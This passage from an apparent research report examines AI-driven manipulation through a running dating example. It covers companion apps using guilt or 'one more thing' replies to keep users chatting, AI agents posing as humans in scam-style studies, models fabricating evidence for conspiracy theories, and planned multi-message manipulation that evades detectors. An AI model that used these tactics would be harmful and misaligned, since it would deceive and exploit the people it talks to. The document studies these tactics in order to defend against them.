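It is also unclear who, if anyone, intended the manipulation. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random. A character that grabs the user's arm to stop them from leaving may be playing a dramatic role that its fans enjoy. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, training or something else. Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way, but it differs from the other apps in many ways besides its purpose.

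The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, send a goodbye, and receive a reply chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time | Intention to stop using the app |
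|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Guilt | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Physical restraint | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one did. De Freitas and colleagues emphasise that engagement rose up to 14-fold, but that multiple is large partly because people sent almost no messages after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective reply gained the app about three messages and 80 seconds of use.

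That reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It withholds something, so people have to answer to find out what it is. The researchers call this fear of missing out, but it's weak evidence that loss aversion kept people in the conversation. People who received the reply were more curious than those who got a neutral one. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received it didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did. The reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

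The guilt message kept people chatting for much less extra time and caused far more resentment. People who read it were also much more willing to warn others about the app. Some participants in the live chats were blunt, and one wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". But more than half of the people who kept talking after the guilt message answered politely, and across all the tactics, three quarters of those who kept talking repeated that they were leaving. They knew they were talking to a chatbot, but they still followed the manners that make it hard to turn down a suitor.

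Users' anger may therefore protect them from the crudest tactics but not from the most effective one, the "one more thing" reply. People rated this reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but it made them no more likely to want to leave the app. A company that tested all six replies and looked at both results would have a good reason to choose it.

If Rob's assistant used the same trick, Nadia would probably want to know what the "one more thing" was. That could get her to reply, but getting her to spend an evening with him is much harder.

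### Four weeks of daily conversation

The people in those experiments had known their companion for 15 minutes at most. In a longer study, researchers from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

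The researchers made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They did this with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait, or subtracted to weaken it. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and talked about themselves, as if they wanted a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version, and also varied whether people discussed personal matters or politics and whether the model could use earlier conversations.

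After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, but attachment had grown. Over the month, people who talked to the warmer versions felt about six points sadder when conversations ended, and their wish for future AI companionship was also about six points stronger by the end. The effects were strongest for moderately warm versions, and the very warmest put some people off.

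Kirk and colleagues interpret this as increasingly wanting something while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. They classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern, and estimated that one more person would show it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed personal matters, the estimate was one more for every 11.

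The word "addiction" could make these effects sound larger than they are. Sadness at parting rose for every version, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Given the option at the end of the study, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye, with no significant difference overall between the relationship-seeking and cold versions. People may say goodbye to a cold chatbot for reasons other than attachment, but this was the study's main check on participants' self-reported feelings, and its result was mixed.

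After a month, people who had used the warm chatbot had the same emotional health as people who had used a cold version, and any difference in their social health was too small to distinguish from chance. People who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics. They were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, so they may have missed out on a benefit without being harmed. But the researchers didn't assign people to those two groups at random.

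Giving the model access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference to how attached people became. Even people whose model had no memory thought the relationship-seeking versions were more personalised than the cold ones. An assistant may therefore be able to make Nadia feel understood without knowing much about her.

This study isn't evidence of manipulation, because the model had no covert goal and nobody told it to keep people from leaving. But it does show that developers could easily reward warmth in training that people later tire of, because they often collect ratings after short conversations, when warmth looks best. It also shows how attachment can grow from a few minutes of conversation a day, which somebody with worse intentions could exploit.

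### Romance fraud

In a *romance-baiting scam*, criminals spend weeks becoming someone's friend or partner by text, then persuade them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from such operations. Most had done low-level work, and many of those were human trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to take part.

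In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, for tasks such as translation and drafting replies. None described an operation that had handed whole relationships to AI. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper, and gangs kept the final stage, taking the money, for experienced staff.

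These operations assess each target's weak points, which dating products aren't known to do. They look for signs of loneliness as well as wealth, and drop people who seem too sceptical. One survivor remembered being taught about a personality test. This is a crude persuasion profile, but according to the interviews, people make these judgements, and nobody measures how strongly a particular bias affects the target.

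To compare AI with human operators, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online. For a week, each volunteer exchanged messages with two partners, a person and an AI agent pretending to be a person. Both partners followed a plan based on real scams but kept the conversations platonic. At the end of the week, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

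The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI partner significantly more (p = 0.007). The difference was not statistically significant for how reliable they thought each partner was, and was clearest for emotional trust. One participant said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI.

In the test of compliance, 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) installed the AI's app and 18% (about four) installed the human's. The same volunteers received both requests, so the strength of this result depends on how many installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the chance of a gap this large arising at random would be about 3%. If nobody installed both, the chance would be about 18%.

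The apps also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, with different reasons for each, so some people may just have wanted the productivity tool more. The human partners were also recruits from a university rather than criminals, and they had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal work. The experiment therefore can't show whether an AI could beat an experienced fraudster at gaining trust, though this is plausible, since AISI has found that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

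It does show that an AI system could keep up a false identity for a week with people who weren't expecting one. Some had doubts, but nearly all of these people decided they were talking to a person. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, though the result also suggests that participants could have noticed the clues earlier if they'd had a reason to look.

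Installing a free app is very different from handing over savings. To get people's savings, real scammers use tactics that seem to exploit cognitive biases much more directly, such as urgent chances to invest and invented fees for returning victims' money. Someone who has already put in $20,000 may pay another $2,000 to avoid losing the original sum. The experiment tested none of these tactics, so it is evidence about trust, not about whether AI can exploit loss aversion or sunk costs.

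### How the cases compare

The same model could write for Rob, for a companion app or for a fraudster. The three cases differ in who sets the goal, what the target knows and what the target could lose by agreeing.

| Case | Who sets the goal | What the target knows | What a yes costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating assistant | The user, within limits set by the developer | Who is asking, but perhaps not who chose the words | An evening, and the awkwardness of backing out |
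| Matchmaking agents | Two users and the platform | Whatever the platform tells them | Little at first, then an evening |
| AI companion | The company | That it is a machine, but perhaps not why it wants them to stay | A few minutes at a time, sometimes a subscription |
| Romance fraud | Criminals | A false identity and a false purpose | Often tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars |

Like a fraud victim, Nadia may trust the messages because of qualities that came from a machine. But Rob is who he says he is, and he does want to take her out. She can find out what he's like over one coffee, while a fraud victim may learn the truth only after losing money.

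The companion studies show that people can feel obliged or attached even when they know they are talking to a machine. Telling Nadia that an AI system helped with Rob's messages would correct a false impression, but it wouldn't make Rob easier to turn down, because she would still be refusing a person.

Because people give up different things in each case, a result from one may not apply to another. A tactic that keeps someone in an app for an extra minute may not persuade them to give up an evening, and a person who would install a stranger's puzzle game might never send that stranger money.

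Rob has one reason for restraint that fraudsters and companion companies don't share. If Nadia says yes only to be polite, he'll spend Friday evening with someone who would rather be at home. His assistant won't take that into account if it aims only for a yes, so he would have to tell it he'd prefer an honest no.

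## Detecting, limiting and forbidding manipulation

Rob could tell his assistant that he'd prefer an honest no, but Nadia can't count on him to think of it. Other safeguards depend less on him. Developers can restrict what a model writes, software can check the conversation, Nadia can get more information or time, and companies and governments can set rules. Nearly all the experiments on these safeguards involve a chatbot influencing the person it is talking to, so their results apply most directly if the system writes to Nadia itself.

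### Telling the model to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot, and rated their belief again. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory.

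In one experiment, researchers allowed the standard version of GPT-4o to lie. In the next, with 818 people, they told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Instructions | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Accurate arguments only | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

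Adding one instruction reduced the model's power to promote conspiracy theories by about 60%. The two rows come from separately recruited groups, so some other difference between the groups might explain the reduction. That is less likely, though, because the model was about as good at arguing against the theories in both.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. It often began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. When it did promote the theory, it was 64% as effective as before. Since 64% of 11.9 is about 7.6, weaker arguments account for roughly four points of the seven-point drop, and noncompliance accounts for about three. These figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much as noncompliance,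 although Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to noncompliance.

Both effects probably depend on the facts contradicting what the model is arguing for. Fact-checking software classed 91% of the participants' theories as false, so a model looking for accurate evidence to support them would often find evidence against them. If Rob's assistant looks up the exhibition, though, it will find accurate opening hours, which it could use in a pushy message as easily as in a considerate one.

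Accurate statements could strengthen belief in false theories. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points when the model could lie and by 5.1 points when it couldn't. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression. A model can pick suggestive facts, omit context, or put two true claims side by side so that they imply something false.

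A rule about accuracy can't prevent a system from exploiting a bias by choosing between true statements, as often happens, because the rule applies to one statement at a time. Suppose Rob's system has ten true facts about Friday, including that the garden will be cold and that the band is back in May. It can choose three of them in 120 ways, and every resulting message is accurate. If its goal is to get Nadia to agree, it will choose the three facts most likely to persuade her and leave out that the band is back in May.

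Loss frames and guilt trips can also pass an accuracy check, because neither has to contain a false claim.

Rob could give a broader instruction, such as "Leave her with a fair picture, and make it easy to say no." That is closer to what Nadia needs, but following it takes more judgement, and software can't check it against a list of facts. Instructions can also lose their effect if training rewards the opposite. Wei and colleagues found that a model scored only on persuasion soon went back to tactics its prompt prohibited.

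### Testing whether models refuse

Developers can also train models to refuse some requests to persuade people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how often models tried to persuade someone when asked, with claims ranging from "cake is better than pie" to incitements to terrorism. Leading models almost always refused to help a user commit a crime directly, but many had been willing to persuade somebody else to commit it.

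On clearly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro complied only 35% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's compliance also varied by setting, from about 90% with little reasoning before it answered to about 25% with more. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at either setting.

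We can learn almost nothing about Rob's request from these results. Kowal and colleagues sort requests by topic, and going on a date is a harmless topic. A model should help with it, just as it should be willing to argue for cake. Nadia needs protection from particular methods of persuasion, but the test counts an attempt the same way whether the model gives good reasons or makes someone feel guilty.

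Models that refuse requests on extreme topics may still comply on milder ones. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or argue for undermining human control. In their fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory when told to | False claims | Change in belief |
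|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions. Among the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect. Three models are a small sample, but this result is another reason to doubt that stopping lies would stop manipulation.

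A test of whether models refuse to use manipulative tactics would start with everyday goals, such as getting a date, a refund or a cheaper lease. Researchers could check which tactics the model uses without being asked, and which it refuses when the user requests them. It would usually be best for the model to refuse the tactic but still help with the goal. If a user asks for a false deadline, the model could decline to invent one and offer to mention the real closing date.

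### Spotting manipulation in a conversation

In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had language models play both users and assistants in eight decision-making scenarios. Some assistants tried to help, while others had instructions to steer the user towards a worse choice. They then had a model judge whether each assistant was manipulative, using a prompt that emphasized intentions.

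When the judge had to answer yes or no, it almost never labeled a helpful assistant manipulative, but it missed 73% of the manipulative ones. The researchers then had it give a score from 0 to 10 and set the threshold for manipulation at 2, which reduced the misses to 20%.

A lower threshold usually causes more false alarms, which matter a great deal when most messages are honest. Suppose a dating platform checks 10,000 messages, 200 of which are manipulative. The table compares a strict detector with a sensitive one. The catch rates come from the experiment, but the sensitive detector's 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption.

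| Detector | Manipulative messages caught | Honest messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 54 of 200 | 0 of 9,800 | 100% |
| Sensitive | 160 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 25% |

If the platform blocked everything the sensitive detector flagged, it would block three honest messages for every manipulative one. Some would be from shy people who had spent an hour writing a message that happened to mention a closing date. Showing the sender the flagged line and asking whether it is true and necessary would do less damage. That would help Rob, who doesn't want to manipulate anyone, but a fraudster would click past the question.

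Detection worked best for financial decisions. Pi and colleagues suggest that manipulation about money leaves clearer signs, such as misleading claims about an investment, than manipulation about relationships. Ambiguous replies were also hard to label in the DeepMind study of manipulative cues.

Manipulation is harder to detect when it is spread over several messages. Simulated users accepted the assistants' recommendations in 36% of cases when the assistants could plan and had an extra exchange, compared with 15% without that exchange. A typical plan was to agree with the user's goal, emphasise its risks, then gradually introduce the alternative. The detector gave planned manipulation lower scores, even though it was more effective.

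Checking every message separately gives a detector more chances, but it also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose it catches 27% of manipulative messages and its errors are independent. The chance that it catches at least one of five is

1 − 0.73⁵ = 79%

But with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of 20 honest messages is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Both calculations are too simple, because a detector that misses a subtle style once will probably miss it again. Some manipulation is also visible only across several messages. It's normal for Rob to mention a deadline, but if all five of his invitations have one, Nadia has reason to wonder. A tool that checks each draft separately would miss this pattern, but a platform that holds the whole conversation could detect it.

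A detector given only the text cannot distinguish an honest deadline from a targeted one, because the wording is identical. The developer could instead check the system's instructions or any persuasion profile the system keeps of Nadia, and could also compare drafts written with and without that profile.

The percentages from this experiment are only a rough guide because it was a hackathon project that used simulated users, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models may be better at detecting manipulation, but also at disguising it.

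### Disclosure, warnings and delay

Nadia might not notice manipulation herself. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, people rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. They also rated the chatbot as more collaborative and no more biased.

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, the obvious remedy, could make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against each participant's initial position. People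 who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI can't change its mind. Many participants in pilot studies described an AI's position as fixed or said that it couldn't really hold an opinion. Participants who believed this would have seen little point in arguing, and people who don't look for objections to a view are more likely to accept it.

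A different experiment suggests that disclosure makes little difference. Boissin and colleagues had nearly 1,000 people talk to an AI system about conspiracies and other inaccurate beliefs. According to a summary by ScienceUpFirst, the conversations made people less confident in those beliefs whether they thought the messages came from a person or an AI. The ADL, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes the supposed person as an expert. This may partly explain why the result differs from Tomaino's studies, since people may argue less with an expert than with another participant. The subject could also matter, because evidence may settle a factual question even if nobody argues, but it can't settle a question like when to exercise.

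So a label may not reduce influence and could increase it. The effect may also vary by person. Costello and colleagues found in all four of their experiments that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were more resistant.

Neither disclosure experiment covers a message that an assistant drafts and Rob sends. If Nadia learns that he had help, she is still answering Rob, who can change his mind about Friday. Tomaino's result is more relevant if the system holds the conversation itself and discloses this. Nadia might then think it pointless to object that she's tired and pick one of the times it offers.

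Disclosure is still useful, because Nadia can't take a machine's help into account if she doesn't know about it. But she wouldn't learn from "I had some help with this" why the app mentioned Sunday, so she couldn't tell whether the deadline was targeted at her.

A warning can be more specific than a label, but in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot kept most of its influence despite the warning.

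Correcting false claims afterwards has better support. At the end of their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues told the misled participants that the chatbot had deceived them, then had a chatbot rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the original conversation. But this correction came immediately, from someone who knew exactly which claims were false. Nadia has no such service. A friend could tell her that the exhibition runs until March, but nobody can correct "you'll miss the band" if it's true.

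Delay could help for a different reason, since it gives Nadia time to check a claim or ask a friend. EU law similarly gives people 14 days to cancel most online purchases. Delay should especially weaken a false deadline, which works by discouraging her from waiting. It may do less against guilt, which could last all week. If present bias made a distant date look easy, a simple way to cancel near the day would help her more than an extra evening to decide.

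These experiments didn't test a delay, but one result suggests that people become more careful when others can see what they think. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote social media posts before and after talking to the model. When the model complied, arguing for a theory changed private beliefs about as much as arguing against it, but had much less effect on what people said they would post. Talking to a friend before answering Rob might make Nadia similarly cautious.

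### Developers' rules on influencing a third person

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish documents that deal with manipulation, but they give someone in Nadia's position very different amounts of protection.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, is the most specific. It allows Claude to influence people with evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but rules out "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". It also counts selective emphasis and technically true statements as deception if Claude uses them to create a false impression. If Claude itself writes to Nadia, these rules would seem to exclude even an accurate loss frame that Claude chose because she is loss-averse.

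Under the constitution, Claude should also suspect that it is manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable telling them how it is trying to influence them, or if it expects they'd be upset to find out. Mentioning a real deadline passes this test, but using a deadline to target someone's biases probably doesn't.

When Claude only drafts for Rob, its honesty rules don't settle what it may write, so it has to weigh harms and benefits. Askell and Carlsmith hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions than for what a user requests. If Rob asks only for help getting a date, a false deadline would be Claude's own idea, so it would be harder to excuse. If Rob explicitly asks for some pressure, Claude should consider how likely and serious the harm is, and whether Nadia is vulnerable. It might refuse to exploit her recent break-up but agree to write something mildly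 pushy.

Some protections in the constitution also apply specifically to users. A company that builds a product on Claude can't have it manipulate users against their interests, such as by creating false urgency. When a company and its users conflict, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude not to follow the company if this would mean deceiving users in ways that damage their interests. They apply the same limit to third parties only when the harm would be significant. Nadia still benefits from Claude's general honesty if it writes to her, but the document gives her less explicit protection than Rob.

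OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attention to the circumstances of the people a model's actions affect, which would include Nadia. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and a false deadline weakens Nadia's ability to do so.

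But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and here that intent is Rob's. The values agree if Rob wants Nadia to choose freely. If he wants a yes by any means, a model has to decide how to weigh his wishes against her ability to choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A true deadline that a system picks for its effect on one person is one such case.

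The version that OpenAI replaced, its *Model Spec* (2025), had a more direct rule that the company wouldn't allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". "Targeted" could cover a campaign against one person. But the rule appeared beside concerns about human control of AI and participation in civic life, so OpenAI probably had larger threats in mind than a pushy text message.

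*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind uses to track dangerous abilities in its models. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct interactions with AI, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The level measures what a model can do, so it doesn't determine how Gemini should answer Rob. A single date is also far from severe harm, and a draft that Rob sends isn't a direct interaction between Nadia and the model.

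It can also be hard to tell whether a model has become more dangerous in this sense. Kowal and colleagues note that Google found Gemini 3 Pro more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but saw no evidence that it was more effective at it. They point out that the average effect had roughly doubled, but the estimates were very imprecise and the tests had too little data to show whether the increase was real.

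The table compares how the three approaches apply to Nadia.

| Developer | If the system writes to her | If it drafts for Rob |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude shouldn't lie to her or exploit her biases | Claude weighs the harm to her against the benefits |
| OpenAI | Honesty, care and human agency favour her | The same values apply, alongside faithfulness to Rob's intent |
| Google DeepMind | The threshold covers only severe harm | The threshold covers direct interactions, so probably not |

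Published rules describe how a company wants a model to behave, but the model may not follow them. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is imperfect. In the conspiracy experiment, about two in five of the claims Claude Opus 4.6 made in support of the theories were false, although Anthropic had published its rules against lying. Researchers had told the model it could invent evidence, but the people reading its messages hadn't agreed to that.

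### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans two kinds of manipulation, and the bans have applied since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), a company may not sell or use an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
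3. The person makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely, but the provision doesn't require deception or impaired reasoning.

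The bans were narrower in the Commission's draft. An article on the OECD's AI policy website, *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, objected that the draft concentrated on subliminal techniques, even though a meta-analysis had found their effects to be small and statistically insignificant. It proposed that psychological differences between people should count as vulnerabilities if a system measures and exploits them, and that the list of harms should include harm to people's time and autonomy.

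The final Act does cover manipulative and deceptive techniques that aren't subliminal. But it doesn't list psychological traits as vulnerabilities, so Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't protect Nadia on the basis of her loss aversion. Being lonely after a break-up probably wouldn't qualify either, since the Act's examples of a specific social or economic situation include extreme poverty and belonging to a minority. Exploiting her loss aversion could still count as a manipulative technique under Article 5(1)(a). The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans describe such techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases or other weaknesses.

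The condition of significant harm excludes most dating messages. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on how severe, lasting and reversible it is. Suppose Rob's system invents a closing date and Nadia goes to the exhibition only because of it. The message is deceptive and it changed her decision, but a dull evening is hardly significant harm. The OECD article's proposal on people's time would fit her case much better.

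However, harm can accumulate, and the Act doesn't require it to be intentional. A companion app that gradually isolates a user from friends could meet the condition, and an AI system that persuades someone to give up their savings almost certainly would. A regulator might also argue that a dating company harms its members as a group if its assistant deceives thousands of them, but the case would be weak if each member only wasted one evening.

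Rob also benefits from an exemption. The Act's obligations for people who use AI systems don't apply to an individual's purely personal, non-professional activity, such as asking Nadia out. A gang that runs romance scams for money could hardly claim this exemption. The company that sells Rob the assistant isn't exempt either, and if it breaks the bans it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

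The Act's transparency rules may do more for Nadia than its bans. If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50 requires its provider to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty was originally due to apply from August 2026. It falls on the provider, so it applies even though Rob is a private user. But if Rob copies a draft and sends it himself, the system isn't interacting directly with Nadia, and this rule doesn't require anyone to tell her that AI was involved.

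In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would mainly delay rules for high-risk systems and wouldn't weaken either ban on manipulation. The conditions above follow the 2024 text, so a company should check them against later amendments.

The Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with manipulative web design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. The plans concern how businesses treat consumers, so they could matter to someone whose companion app makes it hard to leave, but they would probably not cover a private invitation. A proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

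British and American law draw a similar line between private life and business. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans unfair commercial practices, and the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. These laws could apply to a dating company that invents a deadline to sell a subscription, but they probably don't cover Rob, who isn't selling anything.

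Fraud law does apply to individuals, but it protects money and property. Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation to gain money or property, or to cause someone else to lose it. American wire fraud law also concerns schemes to obtain money or property. Falsely saying "It closes this weekend" could therefore be part of a crime if it refers to an investment, but it isn't fraud if Rob only wants company at an exhibition.

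Rob could break the law without lying. In England and Wales, repeated unwanted messages can amount to harassment, which requires a course of conduct, meaning conduct on at least two occasions. If Nadia has clearly said no and Rob lets his assistant keep writing to her, he can't defend himself by saying that a machine chose the words.
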